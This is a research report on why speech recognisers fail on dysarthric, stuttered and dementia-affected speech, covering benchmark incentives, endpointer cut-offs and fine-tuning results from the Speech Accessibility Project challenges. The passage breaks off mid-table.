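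A training set can also include a recording but omit its disfluencies from the transcript. This is almost unavoidable in read speech. LibriSpeech's transcripts are based on the text of the books, and Common Voice's are the sentences shown on the screen. If a reader repeats a word and the clip passes the checks, the transcript contains the word only once, and the model learns to output repeated words once.

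Web captions probably have a similar effect, because captioners often tidy up what they hear. How often the captions in training data omit repetitions and fillers is unknown. Toyin and colleagues note that even in research on stuttering, the usual reference transcript omits the disfluencies.

There is better evidence that recognisers reproduce the habits of whoever wrote their training transcripts. Early versions of Whisper tended to add a speaker's name, nearly always the wrong one, because many captions on the web begin with a name. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speakers' names.

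Recognisers can also learn to leave out words. Lebryk and colleagues studied VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose transcripts routinely omit the opening "thank you, Mr President". Several leading models omit it as well. In many cases where the audio and transcript disagreed, a model wrote down what the speaker had said when given only a short stretch of audio around the disputed words. So the model could recognise the words, but left them out in the setting where the official transcripts do.

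Models plausibly skip a stutterer's repetitions for the same reason, but no one has tested this directly. A test would require training the same model twice on the same recordings, once with verbatim transcripts and once with tidied ones. Differences between NVIDIA's transducer and CTC models suggest that the decoder's design also plays a part.

### What the main benchmark rewards

Developers use scores on public tests to help choose models, training data and filters. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* is among the best known of these tests, with more than 710,000 visits between September 2023 and May 2026. It ranks models by average WER. The main English ranking uses eight test sets: two from audiobooks and one each from business meetings, company earnings calls, other financial meetings, TED talks, the European Parliament and a mixture of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. Separate rankings for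 long recordings and other languages add interviews with African American speakers and more read speech. None of the test sets is a collection of disordered speech, and the scoring removes filler words.

Discarding all severely dysarthric speech would therefore not worsen a developer's results on this leaderboard, or on the 14 tests Ngo and colleagues used to measure the benefit of their filters. Those tests can show that a filter helps typical speakers, but not whether it harms anyone else.

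Progress on the leaderboard carries over only partly to disordered speech. The table compares the leaderboard's March 2026 averages with Moure and colleagues' results on SAP recordings.

| Model | Leaderboard WER | SAP WER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| Voxtral-Small | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Parakeet | 6.1–7.4%, depending on version | 15.9% |

Qwen3-ASR made 23% fewer errors than Whisper on the leaderboard but only 7% fewer on the SAP recordings. Parakeet ranked above Whisper on the leaderboard in every version listed but did worse on SAP. That reversal may not be reliable, since Nguyen and colleagues found that a larger Parakeet model and Whisper performed about equally on another selection of SAP speakers.

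Some leaderboard gains may come from repeating errors in the official transcripts rather than from better recognition. Lebryk and colleagues, who work at the voice technology company Hume AI, tested 11 open models on VoxPopuli. A panel of four recognisers flagged 1,113 places where the official transcript was probably wrong, and human checkers also found 93% of these errors. They then counted how often each model repeated the transcript's error instead of writing what the speaker had said. The six models with the lowest WER, between 5.4 and 5.8%, repeated 18 to 30% of the errors. Models with a WER of 6.5% or more repeated at most 10%.

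In a second test, the researchers silenced a number in the recording. The models with the strongest effect still wrote the correct number about 40% of the time on public test sets. Some of these could be lucky guesses from context, but for several models the advantage shrank when a synthetic voice unrelated to the test set read the same sentences. The models had apparently learned to recognise the style of the test recordings and produce transcripts in the matching style.

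The study shows that a small lead on a public test is weak evidence of better recognition in general. Parakeet, unlike Whisper, was among the models that often repeated the errors, which may explain a little of Parakeet's lead on the leaderboard. The study does not show that this kind of optimisation makes recognisers worse for people with dysarthria, because it included no disordered speech and the effect largely disappeared outside the benchmark recordings.

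Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) responded to the problem by announcing 11 private test sets that developers cannot download. They cover scripted and conversational English with American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents, but disordered speech is not listed. The leaderboard's default average excludes the private sets. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes a later addition that covers Hindi and Indian English with 4,888 speakers.

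Adding a test set of disordered speech would give developers a much stronger incentive to reduce errors on it. In March 2026 only 0.63 percentage points separated the first model from the tenth. If the organisers added a ninth test set, made up of dysarthric speech, and a developer cut the WER on it from 14% to 7%, the model's overall average would improve by about 0.78 points. That would be enough to move it from tenth place to first if the others stayed the same. Anyone may propose a new test set, but recordings of patients would need suitable consent.

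The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) runs a competition on recognising disordered speech. It reports that the 2025 round brought the word error rate down to 8.1%, from 17.8% for an older version of Whisper. Entrants could train on SAP recordings, so the improvement reflects the new data as well as the incentive to compete. For the 2026 round, the organisers reserved 193 speakers, including 58 with cerebral palsy and 66 with ALS, for two hidden test sets, so a team cannot do well just by learning the voices in its training data.

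## What goes wrong inside the recogniser?

Errors on disordered speech can arise in the encoder, the decoder or a separate program that decides when the user has finished talking.

### Sounds that run together

To say "t", a speaker presses the tip of the tongue against the ridge behind the teeth, stops the air briefly and then releases it. On a spectrogram, this appears as a short silence followed by a burst. If the tongue is too weak to stop the air completely, air keeps hissing through and the spectrogram looks more like that of an "s". To take an invented example, "tip" may then sound almost like "sip", and the encoder may represent both words with nearly the same vectors.

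Vowels can merge in a similar way. The tongue is high and forward for "beat" and low for "bat". A speaker whose tongue moves less produces both vowels closer to a neutral one in the middle, so "beat", "bit" and "bet" become harder to tell apart. Phoneticians call this a shrunken vowel space.

*Multilingual Dysarthric Speech Assessment Using Universal Phone Recognition* (2026) found that "m" and vowels such as "a", "i" and "u" were among the sounds that differed least between mild and severe dysarthria, probably because they need only simple, stable movements. The measure depends on whether software detected the expected sound, so a vowel could shift somewhat towards the centre of the mouth and still count as correct.

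In *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*, Muthu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for where dysarthric speech causes problems inside Whisper's small version. They used Mandarin recordings of 44 people with dysarthria and synthesised the same sentences in two voices, an imitation of each speaker's voice and a neutral one. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify individual speech sounds from the encoder's vectors without changing the encoder.

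| Measure | Original recording | Imitated voice | Neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters wrong in Whisper's transcript | 90% | 36% | 30% |
| Speech sounds wrong, read from the last encoder layer | 66% | 26% | 4% |
| Finding where one sound ends and the next begins (1 is perfect) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The sentences were identical, so vocabulary and grammar cannot explain the differences. The second row shows that much of the problem is already present before the decoder produces any words. The researchers trained the probes on the dysarthric recordings, so that result is not due to the probes being unfamiliar with such speech.

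Still, the comparison exaggerates the gap between dysarthric and typical speakers, because a neutral synthetic voice is clearer than most people's speech. The third row is less reliable than the second because the software that marked the true boundaries works less well on dysarthric speech. Whisper's small version is also weak in Mandarin, as its 30% error rate on the neutral voice shows.

### Sounds that last too long

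Slow speech gives the encoder unusually long sounds. *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion to Improve ASR on Dysarthric Speech* (El Hajal, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the TORGO collection, speakers with severe dysarthria produce about two syllables per second and typical speakers about four. One typical speaker's syllables most often lasted just under a quarter of a second. For one speaker with dysarthria, they most often lasted 0.4 seconds, and some lasted more than a second. Whisper's encoder produces 50 vectors per second, so a syllable that would normally fill about 12 vectors can fill 20, or even more than 50.

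*Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion of Dysarthric to Healthy Speech for ASR*, an earlier paper by the same group (El Hajal, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of the errors that can result. When a TORGO speaker read "This is not a program of socialized medicine", Whisper's base version transcribed it as "DB, that's a program", followed by about ten repetitions of "I just".

To test whether timing was responsible, the researchers changed the rhythm of the recordings to match an audiobook reader's, without changing Whisper. Errors fell for the more severely affected speakers, mainly because Whisper produced less text that nobody had spoken. Changing the voice but keeping the slow rhythm did not reduce errors. Timing therefore seems to cause some of the errors directly, although the error rate remained high even with a normal rhythm. The true effect of timing may be somewhat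 larger than measured, because the conversion software distorted the speech.

The later paper suggests that a recogniser can learn to handle slow speech. After the researchers fine-tuned Whisper on recordings of other TORGO speakers, its word error rate (WER) was 29.6% on unaltered sentences from speakers with dysarthria. Correcting the rhythm no longer helped, as the WER on the corrected sentences was between 30.1% and 37.2%, depending on the method.

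### When the decoder fills in words

A decoder that receives unclear sound can choose a common word that roughly fits. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study by Apple researchers, gives the example of someone who stutters and says "a- a- add apples to my grocery list". The recogniser writes "had had balls to my grocery list", turning the broken-off attempts at "add" into complete words and "apples" into "balls". With three errors over six intended words, the WER is 50%.

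Apple's recogniser combines separate models of sound and language, so Lea and colleagues could give the language model more weight. They also made it harder for the system to add words. Among 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, these changes reduced the word error rate (WER) from 25.4% to 12.4%. It fell to 9.9% when they also removed repeated words and stray fillers from the output.

This complicates the idea that language knowledge makes recognition of disordered speech worse. Most of the recordings were short, predictable commands to a voice assistant, so a likely sentence was often the right one. The same change could cause errors when someone with aphasia says an unusual or invented word. The benefit also depends on the reference transcript, which recorded the intended sentence.

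### Which disfluencies cause errors?

Repeated sounds and words cause more recognition errors than fillers do. In the Apple study, people who often repeated part of a word had much higher error rates (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly). The correlation was 0.60 for repeated whole words. For stretched sounds, silent or audible blocks, and fillers, it was 0.30 or less and could have been due to chance. However, fillers appeared in only 2.8% of the recordings, so any effect they had would have been hard to detect.

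A repeated syllable is especially likely to add a word to the transcript if the syllable is itself a word. A speech therapist who examined the errors found that "be- become" could add the word "be", while repeating only the "b" was less likely to add anything. The recogniser transcribed one attempt at "vocabulary" as "vocab cab Cavaleri". Added words made up 81% of its errors on these speakers.

A study of people without a speech condition found a similar pattern. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, published in November 2026, Wormald and Harrington analysed five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. They used CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper designed to transcribe disfluencies, and compared its output with verbatim reference transcripts.

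| Disfluency | Transcribed correctly |
|---|---|
| Fillers ("uh" and "um") | 93% |
| Repeated or broken-off phrases | 73–78% |
| Repeated or broken-off words and parts of words | 30–56% |

Both studies found that broken words caused more trouble than fillers, even though Lea and colleagues counted a faithfully transcribed repetition as an error and Wormald and Harrington counted it as correct. The result therefore does not depend only on the choice of reference transcript. However, the 93% figure applies to a recogniser built to keep fillers, and many others leave them out.

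The number of disfluencies alone did not predict a speaker's error rate. The man with the most, 111 in five minutes, mainly said "uh" and "um", and his transcript had about the average number of errors. The man with the second most had many broken words and a WER of 32%, the highest in the group. But another speaker with about as many broken words was not among the three with high error rates.

Wormald and Harrington attribute the worst result to a combination of broken words and fast, loosely articulated speech with the tongue unusually far forward. The speaker with the lowest WER, 3%, talked almost as fast but very clearly. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on individual cases in a sample of only 13 speakers, not on a measured interaction. If these features also interact in dysarthria, where imprecise sounds may occur together with repetitions and false starts, testing each feature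 separately could underestimate their combined harm.

Another approach is to train the decoder to include stuttering in its transcripts. Gulzar, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts*, argue that recognisers are poor at stuttered speech partly because they have learned from fluent, grammatical sequences. They added a disfluency marker to Whisper's tokens and fine-tuned the model on transcripts that contained it. WER fell from 28.9% to 24.0% on English recordings with simulated stuttering, and from 31.1% to 24.2% on real recordings from German therapy sessions. Some of this improvement probably came from training on similar recordings rather than from the marker.

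A second marker, for words spoken with stuttering therapy techniques such as a soft start or a stretched vowel, raised the German WER to 33.5%, higher than before any training. A marker can place a stutter between two words, but these techniques change the sound of the words themselves. Gulzar and colleagues then trained the model in two steps, first to transcribe speech and mark disfluencies, then to classify which words showed the therapy techniques. This reduced WER to 21.4%, whereas training both tasks at once gave a WER of 74.3%.

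### Cut off before the end

A voice assistant also needs a program called an endpointer to decide when a command is over, often by measuring the silence since the last word. Suppose the endpointer waits half a second, and someone says "Set a timer for", pauses for 0.8 seconds and then adds "twenty minutes". The assistant acts on the first four words. The recogniser may have correctly transcribed every word it received, but the command is unusable without the duration.

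Apple had set its endpointer to cut off 3% of commands from the general population. For the 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off an average of 23.8%, and for seven of them it cut off more than half. Blocks had the strongest link with being cut off (a correlation of 0.64), though they had no clear link with transcription errors. WER measured on complete recordings would not include these cut-offs.

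Lea and colleagues then tried settings that made the assistant slower to stop listening. They based each one on recordings of other people with a given severity of stutter. The delay is the time from the end of a command until the assistant stops listening.

| Setting based on | Commands cut off | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
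| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

Waiting an extra 1.2 seconds prevented about four in five of the interruptions. Many people who stutter would probably accept that delay, but applying it to everyone would make the assistant feel slow to most customers. The recordings date from 2020 and 2021, and Apple may have changed its system since. *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) still cites this study as its evidence that endpointers disadvantage people who stutter.

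Long pauses are common in other conditions too. *Pause characteristics of sentence production in Parkinson’s disease* reports that people with more severe dysarthria tended to pause longer within sentences. Addlesee and Eshghi (2024) report in *You have interrupted me again!* that people with dementia pause longer and more often than other speakers, so voice assistants interrupt them.

Recent voice systems have trouble with pauses even in ordinary conversation. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) tested GPT Realtime, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice on 300 mid-sentence pauses, typically about a second long. When the systems used silence to detect the end of a turn, they replied to 98 to 100% of the pauses, though many replies came after the speaker had resumed. With OpenAI's default of half a second of silence, GPT Realtime started talking during 17% of the pauses.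 The researchers chose pauses that a system might mistake for the end of a turn, so the rates are likely to be lower in everyday use.

A voice agent that waits a fixed time before replying can interrupt less often only by replying more slowly. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) calculated that a system for Turkish would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt no more than 10% of pauses within turns. The study did not focus on people with a speech condition, whose longer pauses would require a longer wait.

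Some newer endpointers use the speaker's words as well as the sound. *TurnBench* (2026) found that detectors based only on sound reacted too readily to pauses, while those that used language made fewer false alarms. OpenAI's documentation page *Client Secrets* explains that its word-aware option waits longer if the speaker trails off with "uhhm". In Bastani and Modarressi's test, the most patient version of this option talked during only 6% of the pauses. But it still treated nearly all of them as a cue to reply, usually several seconds after the person had resumed speaking.

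Using the recognised words to detect when someone has finished speaking may help less when speech is disordered. Someone stuck in a silent block doesn't say "uhhm", and a garbled transcript makes it hard to judge whether a sentence is complete. Apple's endpointer already used the recognised words when it cut off nearly a quarter of the commands.

A simpler solution is to let the user press a button to finish, which avoids automatic detection. Dictation programs usually do this, and Cohn and colleagues suggest a similar control for people with cognitive impairment. Amazon's *Turn Adaptive Listening On or Off* describes an optional Alexa setting that gives users more time. If an assistant does interrupt someone after "Set a timer for", it could ask "For how long?" Addlesee and Eshghi found that asking such a question recovered the meaning of cut-off sentences better than having a language model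 guess the rest. They worked with collections of shortened sentences, so the method still needs testing in conversations with people who have dementia.

### Has the speech lost the information?

So far the explanation has been that the words are still in the audio and the recogniser fails to extract them. Dysarthria might instead remove the differences between words. If a speaker's "tip" and "sip" are identical in the audio, no training can separate them by sound, and only context can help.

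Researchers can examine what goes wrong inside a recogniser by comparing it with human listeners. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria* (April 2026), Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues recorded 20 children and teenagers with cerebral palsy, aged 4 to 17, each repeating 14 short phrases and sentences, such as "The blue spot is on the key". Five recognisers and 168 adults who did not know the children transcribed the recordings, with about nine adults per child.

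| Transcriber | Words correct | Rank correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 39% | – |
| WhisperX-large | 48% | 0.82 |
| WhisperX-medium | 46% | 0.83 |
| WhisperX-small | 39% | 0.79 |
| Google Cloud | 30% | 0.77 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 6% | 0.34 |

Speech that people found hard to understand was mostly also hard for the first four recognisers, so their errors cannot come only from peculiarities of the software. The children's age is unlikely to be the main reason either, since Choi and colleagues cite an average accuracy of about 91% for recognisers on typically developing children. They caution that recordings in which a transcriber got everything right or everything wrong may have inflated the correlations. Some of the agreement could also come from the sentences used, because predictable sentences are easier for both people and machines.

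A recogniser's accuracy can correlate highly with that of human listeners even when it is less accurate than they are. If it got 20 percentage points fewer words right than people on every recording, the rank correlation would still be perfect. Google Cloud, for example, had difficulty with largely the same speech as the listeners but got nine percentage points fewer words right.

When listeners and recognisers struggle with the same speech, the information needed to understand it may still be in the audio. The listeners did not know the speakers and, like the recognisers, had presumably learned from mostly typical speech, so both may have lacked the relevant experience. Familiarity with a speaker or with dysarthria can change how much a listener understands. Results from models trained on one person's speech also show that even severe dysarthria can leave usable information in the audio.

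Wav2Vec2 got 6% of the words right and WhisperX-large got 48% on the same recordings, so many of Wav2Vec2's errors were avoidable. WhisperX-large also beat the average listener, so human accuracy is not an upper limit on what a machine can recover. Choi and colleagues warn against concluding that the children were easier for machines to understand than for people, because the listeners had no conversational context and WhisperX may have benefited from being good at completing simple sentences. WhisperX also occasionally invented words.

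If the audio lacks information, measurements of the mouth might supply it. In *Raw acoustic-articulatory multimodal dysarthric speech recognition*, Yue, Loweimi and colleagues (2026) combined TORGO's audio with recorded movements of the speech organs. This reduced word errors by up to 7.6% in relative terms for speakers with dysarthria and up to 12.8% for typical speakers. The small benefit could mean that the audio was missing little. But dysarthria also impairs the movements, so they may be as ambiguous as the sound.

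Retraining gives a more direct answer, because a recogniser cannot learn to use information that is absent. Muthu and colleagues adapted a single middle layer of Whisper's encoder to dysarthric Mandarin and left the decoder unchanged. The share of wrong characters fell from 90% to 69% for speakers not in the training data. It also fell from 30% to 18% for the neutral synthetic voice, so part of the improvement was unrelated to dysarthria.

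## How far does training on disordered speech close the gap?

Fine-tuning means training an existing recogniser further on a smaller, specialised set of recordings. When these come from many people with disordered speech, fine-tuning typically removes a third to a half of the errors, even for speakers whose speech was not in the training data. The speakers who are hardest to recognise gain the most, but the recogniser still gets about three characters in ten wrong when they say an unfamiliar sentence.

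### How fine-tuning and model averaging work

Fine-tuning starts from the parameters, also called weights, that general training has produced. The software feeds in a small batch of recordings and calculates the probability P that the model assigns to each human transcript Y, given the sound X. From this it computes the loss, which is large when the model considers the right transcript unlikely:

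L = −log P(Y | X)

The software then works out how the loss would change if each weight w rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If it is too large, the model can lose what it learned from general speech, and if it is too small, the model barely adapts. The software repeats the step thousands of times, and the engineers test the model on speakers who were not in the training data.

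Once the recordings exist, training a recogniser on them takes fairly little computing. dys-asr trained *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, a recogniser published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, on 621 hours of speech from the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP). The training made ten passes through the recordings in batches of 32, and its 102,240 updates took about 7.4 hours on two NVIDIA A100 processors.

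Many teams also average several fine-tuned versions of a model, weight by weight:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / k

The averaged versions can be snapshots from one training run or the results of separate runs. They normally have to start from the same model, because otherwise the same weight may have a different function in each. Ducorroy and Riad (2025), in *Robust fine-tuning of speech recognition models via model merging*, tried both methods with Whisper on SAP recordings. Their best average of separate runs made 12% fewer word errors than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because each run picks up some accidental patterns from its training examples, and averaging weakens those that differ between runs. Averaging produces a single model, so it runs as fast as any one of the versions.

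### The first SAP Challenge, 2025

In 2025 the Speech Accessibility Project gave research teams the same recordings and tested their systems on the same hidden speakers. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke. The training set had 369 speakers, the development set 55, and the two hidden test sets 50 each. The sets shared no speakers, and the organisers left out test sentences that also occurred in the training data.

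The baseline was the public Whisper large-v2 model, unmodified. Of the 22 teams with valid results, 12 had a lower word error rate (WER) than the baseline, and 17 had a better score for preserving meaning. Ten teams did not beat the baseline on WER, even though they had access to hundreds of hours of disordered speech.

The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, reached a WER of 8.11% on the second hidden test set, compared with 17.82% for the baseline. On the first hidden test set, the Speech Accessibility Project reports about 6% for the team and 15% for the baseline. In *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose Parakeet-TDT because they expected the best results from a recogniser that was already very accurate. It is a 1.1-billion-parameter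 transducer from NVIDIA that also predicts how long each token lasts. The team cut long recordings into sentences, created altered copies of the training audio and averaged several snapshots of the model.

The winner and the baseline started from different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison for two versions of Whisper.

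| Starting model | WER off the shelf | WER of the best listed team using it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Parakeet-TDT | not reported | 8.1% |

Errors fell by 41% for large-v2 and 56% for large-v3. Both teams also changed how their systems split up or preprocessed the audio, which may have prevented some hallucinations, so fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the reduction but not all of it.

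People with Parkinson's disease contributed 73% of the training speech, but recognition improved more for people with ALS. The five best systems had an average WER of 10.1% for Parkinson's disease, down from 17.1% for the baseline, and 7.4% for ALS, down from 16.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the speakers with ALS in the test set differed less from one another. Even so, the result suggests that training on speech from people with one condition can improve recognition for people with another. In *Universal Speech Disorder Recognition*, training a model on the speech of stroke patients likewise improved recognition on AphasiaBank and DementiaBank.

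### The second SAP Challenge, 2026

The second challenge has a better balance of conditions. People with Parkinson's disease make up 36% of its 875 training speakers, according to dys-asr. The Speech Accessibility Project now ranks systems mainly by character error rate (CER), which it considers closer to human judgement. It has also added a live transcription track that measures delay as well.

The organisers have not yet published final results. The challenge is one of 16 competitions this year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and each has a workshop for presenting results (NeurIPS, 2026). Teams have received scores on the first hidden test set, but scores on the second, which decides the prizes, had not been released when Nguyen and colleagues described their entry in November 2026.

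Nguyen and colleagues used about 950 hours of SAP speech to fine-tune the same Parakeet model that won in 2025, then averaged the resulting versions. On the first hidden test set, their best entry had a character error rate of 7.81% and a word error rate of 11.7%, compared with 15.26% and 21.5% for the official baseline.

However, dys-asr reports that a smaller Parakeet model beat the baseline without any fine-tuning, with a WER of 17.45% on the same test set. Nguyen and colleagues' entry made 33% fewer word errors than that model, compared with 46% fewer than the baseline.

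The conditions were compared by testing a slightly earlier entry on 41 speakers who were not in its training data. The table gives the character error rate (CER) before and after fine-tuning.

| Condition | Speakers | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 11 | 7.5% | 4.8% | 37% |
| ALS | 10 | 8.6% | 5.0% | 42% |
| Down syndrome | 7 | 14.7% | 7.0% | 52% |
| Cerebral palsy | 9 | 20.4% | 8.5% | 58% |
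| Stroke | 4 | 20.6% | 8.6% | 58% |
| All | 41 | 12.2% | 6.1% | 50% |

The groups are small, and the 95% intervals before and after fine-tuning overlap for every condition except Down syndrome, though the paper overlooks the overlap for cerebral palsy. Both models transcribed the same speakers, so overlapping intervals do not rule out a real improvement. On the hidden test set, this entry's error rate was 1.29 times its rate for the 41 speakers, partly because small groups include few of the speakers who are hardest to transcribe.

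A second analysis sorted 124 new speakers by how many errors off-the-shelf Whisper made on their speech. It used a single fine-tuned model without averaging. These are the results for sentences that did not occur in its training data:

| Whisper's CER for the speaker | Speakers | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
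| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Fine-tuning reduced the gap between the hardest and easiest groups' error rates from 49.5 to 28.7 percentage points, a 42% reduction. A character error rate of 30.6% means about 12 wrong characters in a 40-character sentence, which will often make the sentence hard to follow. Nguyen and colleagues have not tested whether people can use such transcripts. They did find that several technical changes with no effect on the average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers, so a developer who looks only at the average could harm these users without noticing.

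Results vary even more between individual speakers. dys-asr reports a WER of 11.5% for its fine-tuned recogniser on recordings of the same 124 speakers. Rates for individual speakers ranged from 1.2% to 71.5%, with 65 people below 10% and 12 above 30%. Speakers with Down syndrome or cerebral palsy averaged nearly three times the error rate of speakers with Parkinson's disease.

Fine-tuned models can also be fast enough for live use. Nguyen and colleagues' later live entries had a CER of about 8% on ordinary processors. The first lasting word typically appeared after 0.4 seconds, and the final text about half a second after the person stopped speaking.

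### Why repeated sentences flatter the results

SAP gives many speakers the same prompts, so a model may have been trained on a test sentence even when the speaker is new. Nguyen and colleagues separated the effects of speaker and sentence by holding back some recordings of 300 people whose other recordings were used for training. The table gives CER.

| Speaker | Sentence | Before fine-tuning | After | Errors removed |
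|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | known | 13.9% | 1.5% | 90% |
| known | new | 9.3% | 5.0% | 46% |
| new | known | 16.2% | 2.6% | 84% |
| new | new | 9.9% | 6.4% | 35% |

For new speakers, the fine-tuned model's error rate was 2.58% on known sentences and 6.42% on new ones. The original model made more errors on the known sentences, so they were not inherently easier. Many of them are short commands, which explains part of the difference after fine-tuning. Among recordings of similar length, the gap was narrower, with error rates of 4.89% on known sentences and 8.32% on new ones.

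As with the well-known passages in TORGO, the model may be able to complete a sentence from only a few clear sounds if that sentence occurred often in its training data. This matters most when the sound is poor. For the speakers who were hardest to recognize, the CER after fine-tuning was 16.4% on all recordings, most of which used sentences from the training data, and 30.6% on new sentences alone.

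Which figure matters depends on the use. People repeat commands such as "turn on the light", so someone who mainly controls devices by voice may benefit from a model that knows the common phrases. Someone writing an email should expect the error rate for new sentences. The WER of 8.11% from the 2025 challenge excludes the shared sentences, which the organisers removed, while the 11.5% reported by dys-asr includes them.

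Fine-tuning also reproduces mistakes in the training transcripts. In the second challenge's data, many transcripts include the question shown to the speaker in square brackets, although the recording contains only the answer. The first release of dys-asr was trained with these questions left in, so it learned to output questions that weren't in the recordings. Its WER looked good at 13.5% because the test transcripts contained the same mistake. On the challenge's hidden test set, its WER was 32.1%, well above the 17.45% of the model it started from.

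### Fine-tuning for dementia

Much less speech is available for dementia, but even a few hours can help. In *WhisperD*, Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of Whisper on recordings from DementiaBank and of five people with dementia doing therapy exercises with a robot. After removing long silences and the interviewers' voices, they had 11.39 hours for training and testing combined. The test speakers were not in the training data.

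| Size of Whisper | WER before | WER after | Fillers transcribed before | Fillers transcribed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 89% | 50% | 7% | 42% |
| base | 81% | 43% | 6% | 33% |
| small | 48% | 28% | 5% | 72% |
| medium | 39% | 24% | 4% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reduced the medium model's errors by 38%. The fine-tuned small model also made fewer errors than the original medium one, which is useful for a clinic that wants to process recordings on its own computer.

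The reference transcripts include "uh" and "um", which the original models nearly always left out, so some of the gain comes from learning to transcribe fillers. The whole collection has 2,313 fillers. If the speakers averaged 100 words a minute, fillers made up about 3% of the words, and the extra fillers that the medium model transcribed would explain roughly two of the 15 points gained. The indirect effect may be larger, because Whisper sometimes merged a filler with the next word, as when it transcribed "uh distinct" as "staked".

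A familiar topic may also have helped the model. In many DementiaBank recordings, speakers describe the same Cookie Theft picture, so the model could learn to expect words such as "cookie" and "sink" even from new speakers. The error rate could be higher in ordinary conversation, where topics are less predictable.

Akinrintoyo and colleagues do not give error rates for healthy speakers, so their study does not show how much of the gap between people with and without dementia disappeared. Fine-tuning on recordings of healthy people describing the same picture might have produced part of the same improvement.

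Later work suggests that a good deal of error remains. *Decoding while Adapting* (2026) adapted a fine-tuned Whisper to each speaker in DementiaBank's Pitt collection while it was transcribing. This lowered the WER by 0.61 percentage points (2.99% relative), to about 20%.

### Does fine-tuning make recognition of typical speech worse?

A model that trains only on disordered speech can lose some of its ability to recognize typical speech, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Every update changes weights that the model also uses for typical speech, and the loss doesn't penalize new errors on typical speech because the training data contains none.

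In *Learning to Hear Hesitation*, Kordt, Pekarek Rosin and colleagues (2026) trained a small English version of Whisper on English speech from Malaysian students, then on speech from people with dementia, and finally on speech from people with mild cognitive impairment. Its WER on LibriSpeech audiobooks rose from 3.47% to 8.37%.

They also tested ways to limit the damage. Mixing some earlier examples into each new batch kept the rate to 7.14%, and averaging the old and new weights after each stage kept it to 4.68%. Weight averaging also gave a lower mean WER on the three new collections than plain fine-tuning did (18.9% against 20.2%), although it made the model slower to learn from new data. Training on all three collections at once lowered the mean WER further, to 18.0%, but it requires researchers to keep all the recordings, which privacy rules may prevent.

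Fine-tuning can also make large models less accurate on speech unlike the new training data. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation*, Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on about 350 hours of European Portuguese, and its WER on English rose from 7.17% to 8.83%. A simple average of the original model and ten versions, each fine-tuned on a different Portuguese collection, kept English WER at 7.14%, but its WER on the Portuguese test sets was 11.25%, compared with 8.54% for ordinary fine-tuning. The study involved a change of language and no disordered speech, so the loss from fine-tuning on disordered speech may be larger or smaller.

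Forgetting matters little if only one person with dysarthria uses the recogniser, but it matters more in a recorded conversation between a patient and a nurse, or on a home device that the whole family shares. A supplier could offer the fine-tuned model as a separate setting, but users would have to know about it and turn it on.

### Putting disordered speech into general training

Developers could avoid much of this trade-off by including disordered speech in a general recogniser's training data. Google researchers Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan tested this in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (2024), using a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Universal Speech Model with a CTC decoder. The model was trained first on a huge amount of audio without transcripts, then on about 100,000 hours of transcribed speech. The researchers repeated the second stage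 with speech from 1,246 people in Project Euphonia, Google's collection of disordered speech. This added 1,158 hours, about 1% of the transcribed total.

The software picked training examples from each collection according to a weight set by the researchers, who tried several weights for the disordered speech. The table gives WER by severity, which speech-language pathologists rated.

| Weight of disordered speech | Mild | Moderate | Severe | LibriSpeech | Other US English |
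|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 2.4% | 13.5% |
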